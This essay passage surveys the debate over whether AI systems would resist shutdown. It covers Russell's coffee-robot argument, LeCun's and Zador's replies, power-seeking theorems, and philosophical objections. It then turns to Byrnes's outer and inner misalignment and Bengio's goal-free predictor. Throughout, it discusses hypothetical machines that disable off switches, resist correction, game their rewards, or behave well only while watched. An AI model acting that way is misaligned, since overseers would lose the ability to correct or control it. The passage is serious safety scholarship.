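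The robot gains by disabling the switch only when the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value of the task, is greater than the penalty for disabling it. If the person switched the robot off on one trip in 200, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.995, and the robot would leave it alone. In Russell's version the button carries no penalty, so any chance of shutdown is enough for the robot to disable the switch.

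LeCun proposed adding "safeguard terms" to the objective. In the example, the designer would subtract a penalty if the robot disables its switch. A penalty of 0.09 makes the two policies equal, and any larger penalty makes it better to leave the switch alone. A designer who foresees the problem can therefore fix it with a small change to the objective.

But the penalty applies only to the act specified. Suppose the robot can also take a back corridor where the person can't reach it, which reduces the policy's value by 0.02, to 0.98. The robot then takes the corridor. The designer can add a penalty for corridors, but the robot might then lock a door behind it or set off before the person arrives. Russell worries about the evasions nobody has thought of, and a more capable machine would find more of them. Richard Mallah, another participant, similarly said that there are too many caveats to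 add each one explicitly.

If no outcome carries a reward or penalty, both policies are worth 0 and the robot is indifferent between them. If disabling the switch still carries a penalty of 0.01, the robot leaves it alone. So Russell's result bears on machines with tasks, such as Hawkins's construction robots on Mars, but not on a map with no task.

### LeCun's five answers, and Zador's

LeCun first replied that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off. That is true of a task that ends. But suppose the robot's task is to bring a coffee every morning for 100 mornings, and each morning there is a 0.1 chance that the person switches it off for good before it delivers. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers about 9 coffees on average. If it disables the switch on the first day, it delivers 100. The penalty needed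 to stop it from disabling the switch rises from 0.09 to about 91.

In his next two answers, LeCun wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms to it later, as education and laws do for people. He compared this to building cars without brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi likewise asked why anyone would build machines that aren't aligned with human values.

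"That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered. His examples included social media systems that maximise clicks and fossil fuel companies that maximise profit. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell said this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, because bad side effects had appeared and people had corrected them.

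The Facebook case supports both sides. A competent company chose a bad objective and was later able to replace it, but the system had no plans for dealing with its engineers. LeCun himself said that essentially no AI systems of the time were autonomous, because they were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. That reassurance is out of date, because companies now run language models as agents.

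LeCun's last two answers relied on force. He argued that even a super-intelligent machine has physical needs that leave it open to attack, just as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. He also argued that a second machine with similar computing power, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence for this rule. The second machine would also have to recognise that something was wrong, and a coffee robot that takes the back corridor gives it little evidence of that.

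Zador objected to a different step, the assumption that switching off the human is the best solution. A robot that wasn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, he argued, and an all-powerful robot could protect itself in many other ways, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely solution.

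He is probably right that violence would rarely be the best choice. If the risk of retaliation lowered the value of attacking by 0.5, to 0.50, the coffee robot would do better by leaving the switch alone, which is worth 0.90. But the forcefield is also a way to disable the switch, though a more elaborate one. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. His argument requires only that people lose control of the machine, which can happen without anyone getting hurt.

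LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. But they aren't weaker in the coffee calculation, where an extra 0.09 of expected coffee counts the same whatever produces it. Hardwired fear may well be stronger in animals because it works without thought, whereas an instrumental goal requires the animal to work out how it serves another goal. If so, the difference should shrink in a machine that is good at working this out.

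Yoshua Bengio, who was trying to bring the sides together, said the disagreement depended on whether people can handle value misalignment. He thought it wasn't clear that they could, though it was reasonable to hope so. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success, while Russell was not, because the remaining risk was existential. He also worried that one careless or greedy person could release a dangerous system even if everybody else knew how to build a safe one.

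LeCun thought they might all agree that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when problems appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. He later made objectives and safeguards central to his own designs, and he and Bengio returned to the argument in 2026.

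### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Russell wanted to change the kind of objective machines have. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a robot that tries to maximise what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as evidence that it has misjudged what the person wants.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an errand being worth +1 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch working and lets the person decide, the person will stop it only when the errand would do harm, so this policy is worth 0.6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

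This still works if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly one time in ten, letting them decide is worth 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50, which is still the best policy. But a robot that is certain the errand is worth +1 gets 1 by going ahead and only 0.90 by letting a fallible person decide, so it behaves like the coffee robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

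Bengio liked this approach, but it requires engineers to build a machine that really aims to give people what they want and has well-founded uncertainty about what that is. Training a machine to have that aim could be as hard as training it to have any other.

The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!*, written in reply to the debate, gave LeCun's side a better argument than the one about stupidity. It contrasts a coffee cart whose programmers have settled everything in advance, which is about as dangerous as other machinery, with a servant that can carry out any request in plain English. To fetch coffee, the servant must work out whose coffee it is, how much to bring, whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spills, and that a picture of a cup won't do. It would be strange if a machine worked all this out from general principles but decided that killing someone on the way was fine. A machine intelligent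 enough to be dangerous might therefore have some safeguards without anyone adding them.

One commenter replied that the servant's real objective would be something like "satisfy requests", and that the danger is in how it pursues that objective. It might fetch coffee perfectly while planning to breed creatures whose requests are easier to satisfy. Hawkins's map analogy supports this reply, since a machine could know what people would object to without caring about it. Anyone who accepts the analogy therefore has reason to doubt that a machine's understanding would protect people.

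There is some evidence that language models don't always take an instruction as literally as the coffee robot does. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when asked to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But GPT-4o was only answering a question, and a model might behave differently when it has a task to finish.

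### From one robot to most goals

The coffee example is about one agent with one task. Omohundro and Bostrom claim more broadly that a few things are useful for almost any final goal, and that a wide range of intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. His list is self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

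Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, express part of this mathematically. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating AI as if it were human. They answer that the tendency to seek power can come from the structure of the environment.

Suppose a robot will end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states. Being switched off gets the top reward in only two of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms and a different reward for each state, shutdown would be best in only one in every hundred arrangements.

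The theorems generalise this to any reward function and all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. This is what the researchers mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

They also define a state's *power* as, roughly, the reward an agent could expect from then on if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

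They illustrate the result with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen for ever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most scoring schemes that could be used with the same rules therefore favour staying alive, including many that look nothing like the real one.

Alexander Turner, who led this work, later wrote that the 2019 debate was very confused because neither side had seen that the answer depends on the task environment and on what one believes about the agent's objective. He thought they should have fixed both and debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that training produces it. For example, the coffee robot's best policy changed when the chance of shutdown fell from one in ten to one in 200. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that "any risk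 to the coffee has to be countered", but this is true only if countering the risk takes little enough time or effort. Turner also thought the essay raised one good question, which was why people, who choose the objective, must choose one that rewards seeking power.

The theorems don't answer that question. They apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems rarely learn optimal policies. They also note that designers try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random. They only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat a reward function as the trained system's goal. Reward shapes a system during training, but the system need not end up pursuing it.

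### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but would take too long to earn. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible won't stop to gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

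Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and calculates what she would probably choose. Between any two options, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When there are more options, she has three slight biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. In an illustration of how small the biases can be, Sia chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

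Gallow's results weaken the prediction that a machine with almost any goal would disable its off switch. They don't affect Russell's calculation that the coffee robot would do so, because he specified what that robot values.

Tarsney (2025) defends part of that prediction in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, but a surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing and can also choose others. Survival therefore never leaves an agent worse off, and an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose to survive.

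Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they count outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that a machine that survives but does nothing has the same effects as one that is destroyed, which he admits is an idealisation. Gallow lets Sia care about the difference, so she might prefer to be destroyed. Tarsney's approach seems better for the tasks people are likely to assign, such as fetching coffee, where the machine's existence matters only for its effects. Gallow's is better if a machine's desires could be anything.

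Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes a single outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first situation, where its chance of being satisfied is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so the choice can't be predicted without knowing something about the goal.

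This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which would let it bring about any outcome it liked. Almost any goal would give an agent reason to seek such power, unless it already expected to do well without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may therefore predict much less in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power.

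Thorstad's objection is about how strongly agents would want power. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI would permanently disempower humanity has to show that many agents would want power enough to do that to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of objection, and point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

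Thorstad also challenges the way Turner's theorems count states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. People could then make dangerous machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Someone might reply that a sophisticated machine would see that counting sheep is much like being switched off, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what the machine would do.

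Thorstad has a similar reply to the idea that a machine with safe goals is lucky not to have dangerous ones. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. His upbringing didn't set his values at random, and training doesn't set a machine's goals at random either.

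This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting reward functions. It means the question depends on which goals training produces. Thorstad expects a superintelligent machine to learn human values well enough to avoid disaster, but alignment researchers doubt this, and the theorems can't show who is right.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers two kinds of account, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that neither supports the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. This conclusion, too, is about extreme behavior. Disabling the switch raises the coffee robot's chance of success from 0.9 to 1, and most people would say this promotes its goal.

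LeCun plans to correct objectives after a machine is in use, but the machine might resist if agents try to preserve their goals, as Bostrom claims. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require agents to do this, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Even if they are right about rationality, a planner that scores its options by its present objective could still resist correction. It will give a low score to letting someone replace that objective, because replacing it would lead to less coffee.

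*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't depend on how goals are distributed. It treats the human power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is, and concludes that the agent has an incentive to reduce that disadvantage. But the paper concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction. The same is true of the coffee robot, because any task that a shutdown would interrupt gives it some reason to avoid shutdown, but whether it acts on that reason depends on how likely shutdown is, how difficult evasion would be and any penalties.

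All these arguments depend on the assumption that the machine has goals. Tarsney excludes an agent that values every outcome equally, because it has no goals and hardly counts as an agent. Gallow asks why an intelligent machine should need desires, since it could perhaps play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything, but sets the question aside. Tarsney thinks people will probably choose to build machines with goals, because machines that can carry out complex plans on their own could be worth a lot of money. He doesn't claim that intelligence requires goals.

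## Byrnes's reply that something must judge the plans

Steven Byrnes asks how engineers would get from Hawkins's map, which has no goal, to Russell's coffee robot, which has one from the start. He credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to AGI. He accepts most of Hawkins's picture of the brain and agrees that engineers may copy the neocortex's learning procedure within decades. But he thinks a machine built this way could cause accidents as bad as human extinction.

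In a 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*, Byrnes argued that Hawkins had made a plausible start on safety but left out the hard part, the mechanism that gives the machine its motives. He put it more bluntly in *Two subsystems* (2026), the third post in his series on the safety of brain-like AI: "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" Hawkins wants robots that build things on Mars, so their safety depends on what engineers attach to the artificial neocortex.

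### Learning and steering

Hawkins divides the brain by age, into a new neocortex and an old remainder. Byrnes also divides it in two, but he rejects the claim that the neocortex is new. Birds and reptiles have a closely related region called the pallium, and the earliest vertebrates already had a simple version half a billion years ago. Byrnes instead divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch", meaning that it starts with random settings and produces nothing useful until experience has shaped it.

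By his estimate, more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns this way. This *learning subsystem* contains the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, most of the basal ganglia and the cerebellum. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes fix most of its wiring, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. A squirrel and a person may have similar learning procedures, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's rewards things like high status.

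The steering subsystem also has its own crude senses. When a dark shape expands overhead, often a diving bird, a circuit in a mouse's brainstem makes the animal run. Byrnes argues that genes couldn't have wired this reflex to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will represent a bird. Learned ideas such as debt or soy sauce raise the same difficulty. The hypothalamus and brainstem don't represent them, so the brain needs some way to translate thoughts about them into signals those regions can use.

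Byrnes puts the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia on the learning side of the brain, whereas Hawkins counts them as part of the old brain. So on Byrnes's account, the part of the brain that learns what the world is like also learns which things are good or bad. An engineer who copied all of it would get a system for learning values as well as one for modeling the world, though the value system would be empty at first.

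*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article by an AI researcher in Asterisk, finds support for the outline of this picture, though not yet for its details. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found disproportionately many distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests that much of the brain's evolved, species-specific detail is there. Other laboratories have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help produce loneliness and control mating. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, as one would expect if brains use many separate training signals.

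The same regions regulate breathing, hunger and heartbeat, which might explain their many specialised cell types even if they had no role in what the cortex learns. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes also lists Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists as likely opponents, because they think the cortex has built-in abilities. If they are right, Hawkins's argument is weakened more than Byrnes's, since a cortex with built-in abilities might also have built-in preferences.

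### What goes in the Judge

Byrnes turns Hawkins's story about the tigers into a diagram with two boxes. The neocortex proposes plans, and a "Judge" marks each one as good or bad. If the mark is bad, the neocortex drops the plan and proposes another. Byrnes can imagine a working robot built this way, but he asks what program an engineer would write for the Judge so that the robot wants to build a colony on Mars.

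Byrnes argues that the Judge's program should be fairly simple. A Judge that understood Mars colonies as well as the neocortex does would itself be an intelligent machine, and on Hawkins's view an intelligent machine has no motives until someone supplies them. It would need a Judge of its own, and so on. Byrnes stops the regress by assuming that people write the Judge's program by hand.

A commenter on the review questioned this step. The Judge, they suggested, could be a complicated neural network that was trained mainly to recognise patterns and wouldn't need motives of its own. Byrnes accepted the possibility and said he had simplified the argument for newcomers. But he didn't know how anyone would train such a network. He wondered whether engineers would show it 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it.

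The commenter's point seems to break the regress, and Hawkins's map analogy supports it, since a map contains knowledge but has no motives. The remaining difficulty is the Judge's accuracy. The neocortex keeps searching until it finds a plan that the Judge rates highly, so if the Judge overrates any bad plans, a capable planner is likely to find them.

A simple Judge must evaluate means as well as ends. To build the colony, the robot needs a machine that makes oxygen. The machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. The robot has to think of ways to get some, and the Judge has to mark the promising ideas as good even though it has no concept of a lubricant.

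Byrnes's solution is to pass value backwards from the end to the means. The Judge starts with a good mark for the colony, although Byrnes admits he doesn't know how an engineer would arrange even that. When the neocortex imagines an oxygen machine helping to make the colony possible, the Judge stores a good mark for whatever pattern of activity represents the oxygen machine. It does the same for the gear and then for the lubricant, so its memory fills up with marks for patterns it can't interpret.

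The formula for learning by reward shows how this could work. Suppose the colony has a value of 1, everything else starts at 0, and γ is 0.9. When the robot first imagines the oxygen machine leading to the colony, the error is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the Judge stores 0.9 for the oxygen machine. The gear then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the lubricant gets about 0.73. From then on, any plan that ends with a supply of lubricant gets a good mark without the robot having to think about the colony.

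That saves a lot of thinking, and Byrnes believes the human brain does something similar. But it also gives the robot a learned goal that nobody wrote down. If the engineers cancelled the colony and set its value to 0, the lubricant's value would stay at 0.73 until further learning corrected it.

Byrnes later replaced the single store of marks with perhaps hundreds or thousands of small circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. The brainstem has no concept of a scientist, but a Thought Assessor could learn which patterns in the cortex usually come before shame and pass on its prediction. This is a reasonable guess about how old instincts could respond to new ideas, though nobody has yet worked out the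 circuits in detail.

### Outer and inner misalignment

Byrnes describes two ways the robot's motives can go wrong. In *outer misalignment*, the rule in the Judge differs from what its designers wanted. In *inner misalignment*, the stored values differ from those the rule would assign to the actual results. *The technical alignment problem* (2026), the tenth post in his series, defines the same terms using reinforcement learning. Outer alignment means that the reward function matches the designers' intentions, and inner alignment means that the machine's learned value estimates match the reward its plans would actually bring.

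Byrnes's 2021 example of outer misalignment is an artificial chief executive. Shareholders sue to force the person who set it up to give its Judge a single rule, that a higher share price is good. The person reluctantly agrees because the machine isn't very clever yet. It makes good business decisions for a year or two, but it keeps learning. Eventually it works out that it could tamper with the stock exchange's computers to set the price as high as it likes, and that it should stop anyone from undoing the change.

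Byrnes expects readers to reply that a share price is obviously a bad goal. He asks them to name a better one and write the code for it. Because the Judge doesn't understand the world, its rule will only roughly approximate what people want, and a strong planner may find plans that satisfy the rule without giving people what they want. This has already happened on a small scale. Researchers ran an evolutionary search for programs that could classify images, and got one that worked out the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. Another program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

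Those researchers noticed the trick and could try again, so the cases show that rules have loopholes but not that people will fail to close them. Hawkins could also say that a company wouldn't give its chief executive's job to a machine with one crude rule. Byrnes's story depends on people doing that and then leaving the rule unchanged as the machine becomes more capable.

Inner misalignment can happen even if the rule is perfect, because the machine has to estimate the value of plans it has never tried. Someone punched by Tessa who mistakes her for her identical twin may become nervous around the twin instead. A machine can likewise misidentify what caused a reward. Training may also be consistent with several explanations. If engineers punish a machine every time they catch it lying, it could learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. Both lessons fit all its past punishments,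 and they differ only when the machine predicts that a lie will go undetected.

Byrnes's favourite example is Hawkins. *A Thousand Brains* has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins favours doing so. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan to defeat his own motivation system and still be baffled by the idea that an intelligent machine might do the same to the one its engineers install.

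Byrnes later added that Hawkins contradicts himself. One chapter of the book says that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values by itself. Another says that "we", meaning the model of ourselves in the neocortex, are trapped in a body controlled by an ignorant brute and can use intelligence to imagine a better future. A model without values wouldn't prefer one future to another. Byrnes thinks Hawkins attributes the motives he is proud of, such as curiosity about the universe, to the neocortex and the ones he dislikes to the old brain, when all motives ultimately come from the steering subsystem.

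The contradiction is real, but this explanation weakens the point Byrnes used the example to make in 2021. If Hawkins's wish to understand the universe also comes from his hypothalamus and brainstem, then his campaign against the old brain could be one innate drive opposing another, with no drift in the stored values. Engineers would still have reason to worry, because a machine with several built-in drives, such as curiosity and obedience, might use its intelligence to serve one at the expense of another.

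Stored values that perfectly matched reward would also be a problem, because the machine would predict the most reward from taking control of its own reward signal. If its predictions were inaccurate, it would be inner-misaligned by definition. Byrnes concludes that engineers should want the stored values to match their intentions, even where that makes the values less accurate as predictions of reward.

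### Safety interlocks

Byrnes favours safeguards like the automatic braking in Hawkins's car but thinks they work differently on a machine that plans. Suppose engineers add a small program that stops a robot from copying itself. If the program is too simple to understand the world, a more intelligent robot that wants to copy itself will treat it as an obstacle to get round. If the program is intelligent enough to keep up with the robot, the engineers have to give the program the right motives, which is the problem they started with.

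He still recommends interlocks, especially for a young machine that might do something dangerous by accident. He expects them to keep working in a highly intelligent machine only if its motives make it approve of them, in which case it might even repair a broken one. The alternative is an interlock that no machine could defeat, such as the one Marcus Hutter and colleagues have proposed, with several layers of airtight boxes and electrical shielding. Byrnes thinks it could work, but it has little in common with automatic braking.

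Byrnes's argument applies to a machine that already wants to do what the interlock prevents. A car's brakes are reliable because the car doesn't want to keep moving. Hawkins thinks intelligent machines will also lack such wants unless someone deliberately adds them. Byrnes replies that instrumental goals could give a robot a reason to copy itself or avoid new orders, even if its builders only wanted it to fetch coffee.

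### The exchange on Numenta's forum

Byrnes had already made part of this case in 2020, in a reply on Numenta's forum to the company's research meeting about Russell's *Human Compatible*. Hawkins had understood Russell to mean that a machine with an objective will *always* find a way to stop people from interfering. Byrnes agreed that this was "definitely too strong", because a machine whose objective is to do whatever its overseer wants would plausibly respect its off switch. To take control of the switch, a machine would also need foresight, awareness of itself and its surroundings, and the ability to reason across different subjects.

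Each of these requirements gives engineers something to work on. They could build a machine that accepts correction, doesn't look far ahead, has no concept of itself, or works only on limited tasks. Byrnes said researchers were trying all four but that nobody knew exactly what to specify or how to guarantee it.

Hawkins had also asked why a machine would ignore a new objective, since he would stop if someone asked him to. Byrnes replied that a machine would certainly follow a new objective once it had one, but the danger is that it would prevent anyone from changing its current one. He compared the machine to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who doesn't want to die before finishing it and would be just as unwilling to have brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

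Hawkins's willingness to stop when asked and the novelist's refusal are both recognisably human. People accept many changes of plan but resist changes to what they care about most, so the analogy doesn't show whether a machine would accept a new order or resist it. That depends on whether its designers try to make it value the current task or following instructions, and on whether they succeed.

Another participant in the meeting suggested that a machine should propose its actions and wait for approval. Byrnes called this a potentially amazing step forward, but didn't know how to build it. The programmers of an artificial neocortex control its inputs, its outputs, its learning settings and perhaps some signals for reward and attention. He couldn't see how to set these so that the machine would always make proposals and never make false, confused or manipulative ones.

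One forum member objected that a machine with a single goal wouldn't really be intelligent, because a full model of the world would give it many temporary goals at once. Byrnes replied that someone whose only goal was to understand the brain in order to build intelligent machines would still need to learn about venture capital, management and nutrition. These temporary goals would all serve the main one. He added that Russell's argument doesn't require a single all-consuming goal. Hawkins, for example, has many goals but has pursued one of them for decades.

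Byrnes also argued that scientists should learn how the subcortical structures steer the cortex before anyone finishes building an artificial cortex, just as Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a nuclear reactor before he built the first one. Another member thought it nearly impossible to plan for a problem that didn't exist yet. Byrnes answered that planning only had to produce better decisions than not planning.

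### What the revised series changed

Byrnes first published "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" in 2022 and revised it substantially in January 2026. In the new edition, he treats *reward function design* as its own research programme. Reinforcement learning researchers have always worked much more on how to get high rewards than on what to reward. Byrnes thinks there should be dozens of good ideas about what to reward, instead of the few that exist now, such as rewarding curiosity. He gives the programme four stars out of five for priority, or five when it concentrates on alignment.

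Byrnes expects builders to start with the rewards a machine needs to become intelligent. These probably include curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an interest in human speech. Without that interest, a curious machine might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. Hole made curiosity permanent in his tool, but Byrnes thinks engineers could probably switch it off once the machine had learned that new information is useful. They would have to time this well, because a powerful machine that valued its own curiosity might satisfy it at people's expense.

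Builders will then add rewards for whatever they want done, such as increasing a bank balance, because such rewards are easy to write and work well at first. Byrnes would like them to add something like human sympathy or fairness, but nobody knows how the brain produces those. He thinks a machine could be highly intelligent without them, since some people understand ethics well but aren't moved by it. So he expects that the easiest route will produce capable machines with no concern for human welfare.

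Byrnes also now believes that rewards based only on a machine's visible behaviour will always lead to serious misalignment, and that the only hope is rewards that also depend on what it is thinking. For example, a reward system that could detect an intention to deceive wouldn't have to wait until someone caught the machine lying. But "always" is a very strong claim, and a reward based on thoughts requires engineers to read them accurately.

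The revised edition is more careful about instrumental goals than the 2021 review, which said that people who give machines any goals at all must "go out of their way" to prevent dangerous ones. According to *The technical alignment problem*, dangerous sub-goals are likely when a machine has preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, and can plan flexibly to satisfy them. Byrnes calls such preferences *consequentialist*. Humans have both these and other preferences, such as wanting to act honestly now, and human societies still developed science and a global economy. He thinks a brain-like AGI could perhaps have a similar mixture, though nobody has worked out how to give it one.

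In another addition, Byrnes explains why reinforcement learning has produced many successes if its rewards are so easy to get wrong. Programmers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working until an agent plans well enough to foresee that they will switch it off. The agent would then have a reason to behave well while they are watching. Successes before that point would therefore be weak evidence about what happens after it.

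Byrnes also discusses language models in the series, mostly to explain why they are a different case. He thinks they often follow instructions sensibly because they learned mainly by imitating human text, and that a brain-like machine trained by reward wouldn't get this benefit. The contrast has become less sharp, since companies also use rewards in post-training. Asterisk points out that if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety. His argument against Hawkins would still hold, because Hawkins proposes to build on the brain's principles, but it would apply to a kind of machine that might never matter.

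### A narrow task, a short horizon and an operator

Hawkins's examples suggest an answer to Byrnes. Engineers could give a machine a narrow task, let it plan only a short way ahead, and keep an operator who can revise its goal. None of these measures requires a Judge that understands human values, and Byrnes's concessions support all three.

Byrnes accepts that it may be possible to build an AGI that wants only to do one specific job, such as designing a better solar cell, and has no interest in taking over the world. A machine that cares only about the near future also has much less reason to gather resources. If it spent one day acquiring extra computing power that then saved it 5 per cent of each day's work, it would need 20 more days to recover the time. A machine that cares only about what it finishes by Friday would have no reason to do this.

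A time limit is also much easier to specify than a rule such as "do no harm", because even a very simple Judge can check a clock. It can stop giving high scores after Friday without having a concept of a solar cell. However, a shutdown on Wednesday would still interfere with the week's task.

The operator is harder to rely on. Byrnes describes a handover that has to happen during training. A young machine has unreliable motives but isn't clever enough to stop people from changing them. By the time it is clever enough, it must want to remain correctable. If the operator waits too long or the training fails, the machine may resist correction. Hawkins would say that learning about the physical world is slow, which gives people years to notice a problem, but that helps only if the problem shows in the machine's behaviour.

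Byrnes also doubts that careful builders could compete with a rival whose machines care about long-term results. Even without a rival, the stored values complicate a series of short tasks. In the Mars example, the lubricant kept its value after the engineers cancelled the colony, and a machine that keeps learning would carry many such values from one week's task into the next. Engineers could erase these values each week, but they would also erase much of what the machine had learned about how to get things done.

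## Bengio's goal-free predictor, and LeCun's answer that useful systems need objectives

Yoshua Bengio would rather build a machine without goals than build one with goals and limit it through a narrow task, a short planning horizon or an operator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that estimates probabilities and explains the world but does not act on it. The paper also recommends narrowing what agents know and how far ahead they plan. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI with no hidden goals.

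Bengio agrees with Hawkins that intelligence can exist without goals. But he thinks a machine can pick up goals from the human text it imitates and the rewards it receives, so leaving out a hypothalamus isn't enough to keep goals out, and engineers also have to control the training. Yann LeCun thinks engineers should instead build goals in.

### Predicting without preferring

The 2025 proposal has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Bengio and colleagues want people to use the system to speed up research, check the actions AI agents propose, and help design more powerful AI safely.

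In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared his goal-free predictor to a theoretical scientist who studies data but plans no experiments. He also compared it to the laws of physics, which do not prefer one state of the world over another. A good enough simulator of those laws would be trustworthy because it would have no such preference either.

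This is close to Hawkins's map, and it leaves the same question open. Physicists can check that a simulator's equations contain no preferences because they write them, but nobody writes the rules inside a trained neural network, so Bengio needs an argument that training won't put preferences there. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the part of the system that estimates probabilities, called the Predictor.

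Training pushes the predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement is true given some starting probabilities (the *prior*) and all the evidence in a fixed dataset. They call a predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, when those answers depend only on the statement, the prior and the dataset, and not on the effects they would have.

### Recording text as claims

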